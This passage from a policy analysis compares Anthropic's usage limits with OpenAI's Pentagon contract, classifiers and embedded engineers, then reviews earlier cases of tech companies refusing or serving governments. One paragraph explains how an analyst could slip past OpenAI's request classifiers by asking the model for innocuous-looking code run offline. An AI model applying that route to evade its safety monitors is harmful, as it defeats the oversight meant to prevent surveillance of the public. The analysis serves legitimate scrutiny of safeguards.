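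OpenAI cited this weakness to promote its own approach, writing that other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The California findings about Claude Gov largely support that claim.

The advantage of Anthropic's approach was that its wording ruled out mass surveillance of Americans even if the law allowed it. The Pentagon therefore could not have answered a complaint with a legal opinion that the surveillance was lawful.

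### The terms OpenAI has published

OpenAI published a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February and two more clauses on 2 March. The first published sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow. The same sentence requires that use to be consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols.

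OpenAI's blog post states three red lines as flat prohibitions: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract paragraphs are more conditional. They say the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The clause also cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the testing that such systems must undergo. The limit on high-stakes decisions covers only those that law, regulation or Pentagon policy already reserves for a human.

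On surveillance, the February text requires intelligence work with private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which sets rules for American intelligence agencies. Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose also apply. The text bars "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It allows use in domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that keeps the army out of most civilian policing, and other applicable law.

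A contract's references to laws protect people only as well as those laws do. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the government has relied on Executive Order 12333 for programmes that gathered data on millions of people.

OpenAI says that the agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later secretary could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive. But the published text gives a date for only one directive and otherwise refers to "applicable" law. The essay *All Lawful Use* reports that OpenAI's head of national security said the company intended to freeze the rules this way, but objects that contract law does not usually work like that. Tillipman thinks nobody can judge the point without the full agreement. Even if the freeze worked, it would preserve the gaps in the law as it stood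 in February 2026.

The March amendments dealt with one of those gaps. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios, the original contract mentioned only "private information", so it did not stop the use of personal data bought from brokers. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the first version had left legitimate questions about legal surveillance with AI unanswered. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Under a second clause, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial personal data.

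OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two published clauses contains this exclusion. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Laperruque considered the exclusion meaningful if it holds. He asked whether it covers joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

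In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeated the three red lines, called them contractual restrictions and introduced principles that also apply to OpenAI's Pentagon work. The principles are looser on weapons than the February post. OpenAI wrote that appropriate human judgment does not require a human decision on every action a system takes, and that people may instead decide beforehand what type of target it can engage, where and for how long. A drone that chose its own targets within such bounds could satisfy the July principles but would violate Anthropic's limit and, on a plain reading, OpenAI's February red line. OpenAI maintains that the two texts are consistent. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the limit in the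 February wording.

### The safeguards OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model than on the contract. The Pentagon gets access through a cloud service and has no copy to install on "edge devices", such as the computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. Cloud delivery does make such weapons less practical, since a drone that loses its radio link also loses access to the model. But while the link works, a remote model could still choose targets and send them to the drone.

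Cloud delivery also lets OpenAI run classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and flag or block forbidden ones. The company says it can update them and use them to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The system it described was still partly a plan. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) referred to technical systems that OpenAI "plans to build", and The Decoder reported that Altman admitted the company did not yet fully understand which safeguards a secure deployment needs. Under the July principles, OpenAI's visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited", which is hard to reconcile with the claim of independent verification.

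The remaining safeguard is OpenAI's promise that security-cleared engineers will work alongside government users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, confirms the engineers and allows OpenAI to send them as far forward as the combatant commands. Their job under the amendment is to help government staff set up and use the system, which would make it awkward for them to report the same staff for misusing it. The Pentagon also has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so OpenAI's engineers could watch only a small part of what it does.

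All these safeguards could conflict with the clause that allows all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if a classifier blocks something lawful. Hegseth's January memorandum, which called for models free of usage policy constraints, suggests the Pentagon would favor the lawful-purposes clause. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", its name for the classifiers and related protections, but it has not published a clause that grants this discretion. Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". His remark suggests that OpenAI's ability to keep the safeguards depends on having better models than its rivals.

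According to the California order, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memorandum of 27 February that The Information later published. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, and he offered no evidence that the classifiers would fail.

### What outsiders can read

Most of the agreement remains secret. The Pentagon reportedly made these deals as "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main federal procurement rules. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that such agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the federal spending database. When a member of the public pressed Katrina Mulligan for the wording in March, she replied that she did not agree she had to share it.

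The Intercept sued for the records and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which would probably show what the company can see and do, but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

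*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a released document, an updated contract numbered P00003, that requests a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with that number. OpenAI says the updated contract was an early draft, and that it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The records request had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

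The evidence does not show that OpenAI accepted the clause. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for it, so officials evidently wanted fewer refusals from a supplier whose main protection against misuse is the ability to refuse. OpenAI's spokesman also said the signed agreement contains all three red lines. The company could settle both points by publishing the relevant pages.

### Who detects a breach, who judges it and what follows

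| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who would detect a breach? | Pentagon staff, a contractor or a leaker, since Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, where they have access; elsewhere, the same insiders |
| Who decides whether it is a breach? | The Pentagon in the first instance, though the prohibition does not depend on its reading of the law | The Pentagon in the first instance, using laws and policies it interprets itself; OpenAI decides what its classifiers block |
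| What could the company do? | Object, withhold new models or stop supplying; it cannot switch off a deployed model | Block the request, change the classifiers, object or end the agreement |

The Pentagon has the advantage in any dispute about wording. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, the government can end the deal for its own convenience, while a supplier that disagrees usually has to keep working and claim money later. Agreements known as "other transactions" fall outside that system, so the supplier has only the dispute procedure it negotiated, if any. A ruling might come months or years after the disputed use.

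If the only limit is a promise, the Pentagon can go ahead with the use and the supplier has to complain. A classifier that blocks the request shifts that burden to the Pentagon, and the use doesn't happen in the meantime.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the two approaches could differ. Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of learning about a forbidden use, a 50% chance of winning the argument about it and a 50% chance that its response then stops the use. Its limit would stop 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of forbidden uses. Suppose OpenAI's classifiers block 60% of forbidden requests, and the Pentagon gets half of those blocks lifted. The classifiers would still stop 30% of forbidden requests. If the Pentagon could get every block lifted, they would stop none, and OpenAI would have only its contract to rely on.

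### Profiles of residents from bought location data

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a year of location records for 300,000 phones in and around an American city. The file has device numbers but no names. An analyst asks a model to work out where each phone is at night, match those places to property records and write a profile of each owner, including workplace, place of worship and any protests attended. The agency has no warrant, because current law does not clearly require one for data it can buy.

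US Special Operations Command has already bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired data on the movements of nearly a million Americans.

Anthropic's term would forbid the profiles, even though the purchase was legal. The profiles closely match the example Amodei gave when he explained the surveillance limit. The agency could argue that the surveillance isn't "mass", perhaps by profiling one neighbourhood at a time, or call the project counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports. Neither argument is persuasive when the profiles cover 300,000 people whom nobody suspects of anything. But Anthropic would not see the prompts, so it would probably never have the chance to object.

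OpenAI's February text would probably have allowed the project. The agency could argue that information anyone can buy is not "private", which is close to how the Pentagon's own manual treats it, and that monitoring under internal rules is not "unconstrained". OpenAI's spokeswoman Kate Waters described a much stricter limit than the published February paragraphs contain. In a news report carried by the website techyes, she said the system could not be used to analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way".

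The March amendment is much better. It names commercially acquired data and covers its "use" as well as its purchase. It also refers to "identifiable" information, which should cover a file without names if a model can supply the names. An analyst who sets out to profile the residents of an American city is acting deliberately, so on an ordinary reading the amendment forbids the project.

A government lawyer would still have several words to work with:

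- "Intentionally" and "deliberate" help an agency that says it is looking for foreign agents and that the Americans in the file are incidental. The digital rights group EFF notes that the government has defended the mass surveillance of Americans in this way for years.
- "Surveillance" may not include analysis. Laperruque writes that the government has long applied the word only to collecting data, not to searching data it already holds. Carson doubted that the Pentagon would count dossiers built from federal and commercial databases.
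- "Tracking" and "monitoring" have no general definition in the laws that the clause cites. A lawyer could say that both mean following someone over time, and that a single profile drawn from old records is neither.
- "U.S. persons", as FISA defines the term, covers citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, a student on a visa.
- "Consistent with applicable laws", the phrase that opens the amendment, could reinforce the prohibition or confine it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman finds the wording unclear but thinks the structure of the agreement favours the narrower reading.

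If the contract does exclude intelligence agencies, that would bar the Defense Intelligence Agency but not Special Operations Command, which is not an intelligence agency.

OpenAI's July principles protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the student, and reject using AI to infer sensitive traits, such as religion, and then disadvantage people because of them. But they define the forbidden surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained", so an agency with a signed approval and written procedures could say that its profiles were neither.

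The classifiers might make these arguments unnecessary for requests that should be easy to recognise, such as one to profile thousands of phones at American coordinates. They are less likely to catch an analyst who asks the model to write a program that finds where a device spends the night, then runs it on the agency's own computers. The request would look like routine data analysis, and the model would never receive the American data. An engineer working with the analyst might notice the program's purpose, but a classifier that reads only the request would have little evidence of it.

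Each arrangement fails at a different point in this case. Anthropic has clear wording but cannot discover the breach. OpenAI has a reasonable chance of discovering a crude attempt, but may then have to argue about the meaning of "surveillance" with a customer that has been defining the word for decades.

### Leaving as a sanction

OpenAI wrote in its February post that it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, as with any contract, but did not expect to need to. Duffy responded to this in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations shortly after the dispute. Duffy accepted that OpenAI's structural limits were "not insignificant" but argued that walking away was the only way to force the government to comply. Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away, and the government punished it. Duffy called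 this the "enforcement paradox".

Duffy's argument is strong, though the two cases differ a little. Anthropic refused new terms, whereas OpenAI would be leaving because the government had broken terms it had already accepted, and a judge might be more sympathetic to OpenAI. Duffy also wrote before the courts ruled. Judge Lin has since struck down the wider boycott, so a supplier that leaves now risks less than it would have in March. It could still lose all its Pentagon-related business, because the D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion.

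Retaliation aside, termination comes too late, because the profiles already exist by the time a supplier uses it. A supplier also might not be able to withdraw a model in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. OpenAI has more control over a service it runs in the cloud than Anthropic has over a delivered copy, but the published terms do not specify who could shut the service down on a classified network.

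OpenAI's main answer is that prevention should make termination unnecessary. In its post, the company says it is confident that the safeguards, the contract and existing law together mean that mass surveillance "cannot happen". The July principles add milder options than leaving by allowing the company to "narrow, suspend, or end" a partnership. Suspending one service for one command would disrupt both sides less than a complete break, so the Pentagon has more reason to believe that OpenAI would do it. But a government determined to punish a supplier could also do so over a suspension.

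OpenAI's more recent *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026) offers public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also promises to pilot tools that would let authorised reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a government decision. These reviewers could recognise the location-data project even if the analyst had split it into innocent-looking requests, because they could compare the prompts with the agency's other records. The reviewing institutions would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials could see them, so OpenAI might never learn of a breach.

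OpenAI says in the same post that it does not oversee the government and should not, and that authorised agencies and oversight bodies decide whether official conduct is lawful. This is a reasonable view of a company's role, but it weakens the February agreement because the published limits mostly refer to the law. To decide whether the Pentagon has broken them, OpenAI would often have to decide whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

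## What earlier refusals and partnerships achieved

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is less than a year old and mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well its limits have worked. People on both sides therefore cite older disputes between technology companies and governments. The main questions in each are what the state wanted, whether it got it anyway, and how long the company held its position.

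### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people at an office party in San Bernardino, California, and then died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's iPhone but could not unlock it. In February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to give "reasonable technical assistance", including disabling the phone's auto-erase feature, according to DW's *Apple refuses court order* (2016).

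An iPhone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it made users wait longer and longer between guesses. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the operating system that removed these protections and accepted guesses from a computer. An iPhone needed about 80 milliseconds to check each passcode, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit combinations in under 14 minutes.

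Apple had already handed over the data it held and made engineers available to advise the FBI, but it refused to write the software. Its *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) argued that the technique would work on any number of iPhones and that nobody could guarantee the government would use it only once. Apple also objected to the FBI relying on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law about court orders, instead of asking Congress for a new power.

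The government dropped the case on 28 March, after an outside company broke into the phone, reportedly for around $1 million. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that a contractor known to one FBI unit had been almost 90% of the way to a solution at about the time the government went to court. So a substitute was much closer than the officials pressing the case had realised.

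The FBI got its data despite Apple's refusal, but the refusal made access to phones more expensive and less certain. A tool from Apple would have been a cheap and reliable way into many phones. The outside company's method depended on a flaw in particular models, and Apple can repair such flaws once it learns of them. Police forces now buy phone-cracking tools from specialist companies such as Cellebrite.

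No appeals court ruled on whether the government could compel Apple to write the software. A magistrate judge in New York sided with Apple in a separate drug case, and a Senate proposal to require such help never became law. Apple took the same position in 2020 over two phones that belonged to a gunman in Pensacola, Florida, and the FBI again unlocked them without Apple. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new British users after the UK government reportedly ordered it to provide access. Apple said it had never built a back door and never would.

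Apple resisted an order to make something new, whereas Anthropic declined to let a customer use an existing product for two purposes. The closest equivalent to Apple's order would have been an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards, which the government never issued.

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people, and Google supplied some of the AI. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and that some resigned the following month. In early June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges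 Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

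Google's principles could be read as allowing Project Maven, the project that led the company to write them. Software that labels trucks in a video does not injure anybody, and its supplier could say the main purpose is to save analysts' time.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Palantir became the main contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft reportedly worked on the project too. By 2026, US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven system, which included Claude, to identify targets in Iran. Google's departure may have slowed the project in 2019, but no public evidence settles that.

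The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The advisory board that drafted them started work in 2018, soon after the protests at Google, so the protests may have helped bring them about. The board's members also had other reasons to want such principles.

Google kept the Pentagon as a customer. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a large military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers for JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion.

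On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The new text refers to human oversight, international law and human rights but rules out no category of use. The original pledges had lasted six years and eight months, and Google could drop them without anyone's permission. By May 2026 it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

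### Microsoft's decision to stay

Four months after Google published its principles, Microsoft explained why it would not follow Google. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, and that the people who defend the country deserve its best technology. He also thought that governments could not deal wisely with autonomous weapons if the people who knew the technology best withdrew from the discussion. Microsoft employees who objected could ask to move to other work, much as OpenAI employees can now.

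Smith told Versano and Heath soon afterwards that Microsoft would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged. That December he promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Microsoft reaffirms support for DOD* (2018). The promise weakens his argument, because a supplier that promises to withhold nothing has given up the threat of leaving, which Hirschman thought gave complaints much of their force.

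Microsoft won Pentagon business, beating Amazon to the JEDI cloud contract in 2019. The Pentagon cancelled that contract in 2021 after a long legal fight, and Microsoft shares the replacement with Google, Amazon and Oracle.

Its influence on policy is harder to find. The clearest example concerns police rather than military use. Microsoft had called for laws on facial recognition since 2018, and in March 2020 Washington State passed one that it supported. The law requires public agencies to publish a report before they use the technology and usually to get a warrant for continuous surveillance. The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft, and the ACLU's state branch opposed the bill because it wanted a moratorium. Microsoft used its influence to support rules that still allowed agencies to buy the technology.

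The public record on military AI mostly shows that Microsoft had access to policymakers. Smith (2021) testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about the future of military computing, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz sat on a national commission on AI and security that reported the same year. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud sat on the same commission, although Google had just left Project Maven. Google evidently kept its place in the debate after refusing a contract, even though Smith had used the need to keep such a place as one of his two main arguments for continuing to work with the military. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon abandoned a use because Microsoft objected, though officials and suppliers would have little reason to publicise such a decision.

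### Police facial recognition in 2020

Police use facial recognition to compare a face in a photo or video with a database of known people. Three large companies restricted this use within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd.

IBM acted first, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and opposed using any supplier's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). IBM would still support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon then barred police from using its Rekognition service for one year to give Congress time to legislate. Microsoft said it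 would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it.

Police forces kept using facial recognition. The three companies had never been their main suppliers, and Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to US police departments at the time. Specialists such as Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites, continued to sell. The suppliers that remained were less cautious than those that left, which is consistent with the replacement argument. But the large companies had sold so little to police that their departure can't have changed much.

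Congress has not passed the national facial recognition law that Amazon and Microsoft wanted, but some states have passed their own. Maine tightly restricted police use in 2021, and Virginia passed a near-ban that year but loosened it the next. The companies may have helped, but the movement for such laws was already under way by 2019, when San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology.

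Amazon extended its ban in May 2021 "until further notice", and the ban still applies (La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian*). Microsoft's restriction also stands because its condition remains unmet. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract to build a biometrics system with face matching for the British Home Office, and argued that this was not general-purpose facial recognition.

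Amazon's ban covers police but not armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported on leaked documents about Rolling Stone, an Israeli military department that keeps records on Palestinians. According to *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), a summary of the reporting, the department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition, and told Amazon beforehand. The documents do not show that Rekognition led to any particular arrest or airstrike, and the military also used the service to help identify Israeli hostages. Amazon responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers do with its services (IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon*). Anthropic's limit on surveillance is similarly narrow, since it protects only Americans.

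### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the closest precedent for a supplier enforcing a limit on a state customer it continues to serve. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, wanted to keep more intercepted Palestinian phone calls than military servers could hold, so it used Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its internal goal was to store a million calls an hour. Israeli intelligence sources told the Guardian that the military had used the archive to prepare airstrikes in Gaza and support arrests in the West Bank.

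Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. After employees protested about its Israeli contracts, the company interviewed dozens of staff, hired an outside firm and reported in May 2025 that it had found no breach. On 6 August the Guardian published its account of the archive. Microsoft then opened a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling (Microsoft, 2025).

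The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the stored data, because the company had promised its customers privacy. They found that the Israeli defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's story. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

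Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, according to the Guardian's report, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there.

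Amazon could have found it much harder to cut the unit off. Amazon and Google hold Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli state. Its terms reportedly forbid them to suspend Israel's access even if it breaches their usual terms of use. Microsoft had refused the tender's terms, according to *מאחורי המעבר המסקרן בתעשיית המחשוב הישראלית* (גלעד, 2026), a Hebrew commentary in the business newspaper Globes. Microsoft thus kept the freedom to withdraw but lost the larger contract. The customer could then move its data to companies that had given up that freedom.

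Microsoft withdrew only some of its services. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, confirmed that the company still sold the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, citing Middle East Eye, reported that one contract for software licences was worth about $125 million and ran until 2027. Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended. The June summary did not list the suspended services either.

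No law followed, but Microsoft changed its procedures. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, regular reviews when circumstances change, and closer attention to how staff with foreign security clearances work. It also gave employees an anonymous way to report misuse. These steps should help with the next contract, but they do not let Microsoft see what a customer stores. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) pointed out that nobody at Microsoft ever learned exactly what was in the archive. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) made the related criticism that journalists, not the company's human rights checks, had found the misuse.

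Microsoft had a long commercial relationship, staff in the country and a clear rule, but these were not enough to let it see what the customer was doing, and it missed a very large project. OpenAI might do better, since its classifiers are supposed to scan requests as they arrive, whereas a storage company deliberately avoids reading its customers' files.

Acting also did Microsoft some harm in Israel. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described the company's image there as at a low. The previous head of the Israeli business had left after the internal investigation. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported that some defence systems have moved to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry will probably seek smaller contracts when it renews. Part of that loss would have happened anyway, because government bodies were already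 moving to the companies that won Nimbus.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the state wanted | What the company did | Did the use stop? | Who replaced it? | Law or policy afterwards | How long the position lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2016 | Software to help guess an iPhone's passcode | Refused to write it | No, but Apple's tool never existed | An outside company the FBI paid | No federal law | Apple refused again in 2020 |
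| Google, 2018 | AI to label objects in drone video | Let the contract end and published limits | No | Palantir and others | Pentagon AI principles in 2020; link uncertain | Six years and eight months |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Cloud computing and other technology | Kept supplying | Microsoft refused nothing | Nobody | State law on facial recognition; no visible effect on weapons | Still a supplier |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Facial recognition for police | Restricted or ended sales | No | Clearview AI and other specialists, already in the market | No federal law; some state limits | Amazon's and Microsoft's limits still apply; IBM's proved narrow |
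| Microsoft, 2025 | Storage and AI for intercepted calls | Disabled some services | Apparently not | Reportedly Amazon, if the planned transfer happened | New checks inside Microsoft | Still applies |

Companies kept their limits longest when they had built their business around them or had little revenue at stake. Apple markets privacy to hundreds of millions of customers, so abandoning its position would have damaged its main product. Amazon and Microsoft gave up few police contracts. Google eventually dropped its pledges, which covered a growing market where its competitors were earning money. Anthropic's limits also cover such a market, but it has already lost the business that Google dropped its pledges to pursue.

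### What so few cases can show

In all four refusals, the state seems to have obtained what it wanted or something close to it, but four cases are too few to establish how often refusal fails. If governments found a substitute after only 47% of all refusals, four refusals chosen at random would still all end in substitution about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The data are therefore compatible with governments finding a substitute anywhere from about half the time to every time.

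These cases are also not a random sample. A refusal usually becomes famous because a government fights it or employees protest, and governments fight hardest over things they badly want, which they will also work hardest to get elsewhere. When an official accepts a company's refusal and gives up, it goes unreported. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often refusal fails.

The effects of engagement are even harder to observe than those of refusal. An engineer who talks a military customer out of a bad idea may leave no evidence beyond a few emails on a classified network. Secrecy also hides engagement's failures. Employees and journalists were already questioning Microsoft's Israeli military contracts when the company's first review found no breach. The public learned of Unit 8200's archive of calls only through leaked documents and insiders' accounts.

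The cases also influenced one another, so counting them as independent tests would overstate the evidence. Microsoft wrote its 2018 statement in response to a debate that Google's withdrawal had intensified, and the three facial recognition companies acted in the same week under the same public pressure. Amazon restricted a use in one case and, in another, was the reported destination for data that another company had turned away.

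Even a detailed history cannot show what would have happened if the companies had chosen differently. If Google had stayed in Project Maven, its engineers might have secured better testing or helped the Pentagon select targets sooner. If Amazon had sold freely to police, Congress might have acted faster because the problem would have been more visible. The protests of 2020 pushed both companies and legislators to act, so a law that followed a company's announcement did not necessarily result from it.

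Preventing the use is also only one measure of success. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that companies should be judged by whether they meet their responsibilities under international human rights standards. By that measure, Microsoft could have been right to stop helping Unit 8200 even if the only effect was a delay of a few days while the unit moved its files.

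A small set of cases is better at disproving general claims than at proving them. Google's return to military work shows that a company that refuses the Pentagon once does not always lose it for good. Microsoft's experience in Israel shows that a supplier can work closely with a customer and still not notice misuse. Apple's case shows that a refusal can keep a dangerous tool from being built even when the government gets the particular data it asked for.

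Records of what officials believed and what alternatives they had would be more informative than further examples of famous disputes. The inspector general's report on the San Bernardino phone is the best example among these cases, because it established how close the FBI was to finding another way to unlock the phone when it demanded Apple's help. No comparable public inquiry has examined how much Google's departure delayed Project Maven, or whether Microsoft's advice ever changed a Pentagon decision.

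## What happened after Anthropic refused

By October 2026 the Pentagon said it had replaced Claude with models from Anthropic's competitors. The switch had taken about seven months, during which the Pentagon was fighting a war with Iran and government officials kept talking to Anthropic.

Each view of the refusal implied different expectations for those months. If the firm-line view was right, the refusal should at least have delayed the two forbidden uses or encouraged other companies to hold similar limits. OpenAI expected engagement to spread its terms to other suppliers and calm the conflict. If the state-authority view was right, the government could manage without a supplier that insisted on limits, and depending on one was dangerous.

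### The companies that took Claude's place

Some competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic's talks failed. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 11 February that Google and xAI had already agreed to the all-lawful-uses clause for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, and had removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI had just accepted the clause too, after months of deliberating over whether its employees would tolerate it. OpenAI offered the Pentagon the ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. Some OpenAI employees favoured the deal because they did not want xAI's chatbot, Grok, to gain an advantage, which is a version of the replacement argument.

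Claude had a special position on the classified networks. On 1 May the War Department announced that eight companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would supply those networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement mentioned no other limits, but company statements and press reports describe some.

| Company | When the classified agreement became public | Known limits on use |
|---|---|---|
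| xAI (SpaceX) | Reported in February, announced on 1 May | None beyond lawful use |
| OpenAI | 27 February | Its three red lines, as qualified in the contract |
| Google | Reported on 28 April | A statement that the system should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight |
| Nvidia | 1 May | Reportedly, respect for civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law |
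| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection | 1 May | None beyond lawful use |

The list overstates how many substitutes for Claude the Pentagon had, because Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing and host other companies' models. It also combines companies that had active contracts with others that would sign formal ones later, according to an official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the models would reach the classified networks.

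Installing a new model was slow even on GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the platform, but the Pentagon did not add it and Grok until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The state-authority view was therefore right that the Pentagon could replace a supplier that set limits, though this took longer than Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" suggested. Supporters of the firm-line view can point to a delay of some months before another model could do all of Claude's work. It is unclear whether this delayed either forbidden use, because the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and its actual plans are secret.

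### Weaker limits at Google

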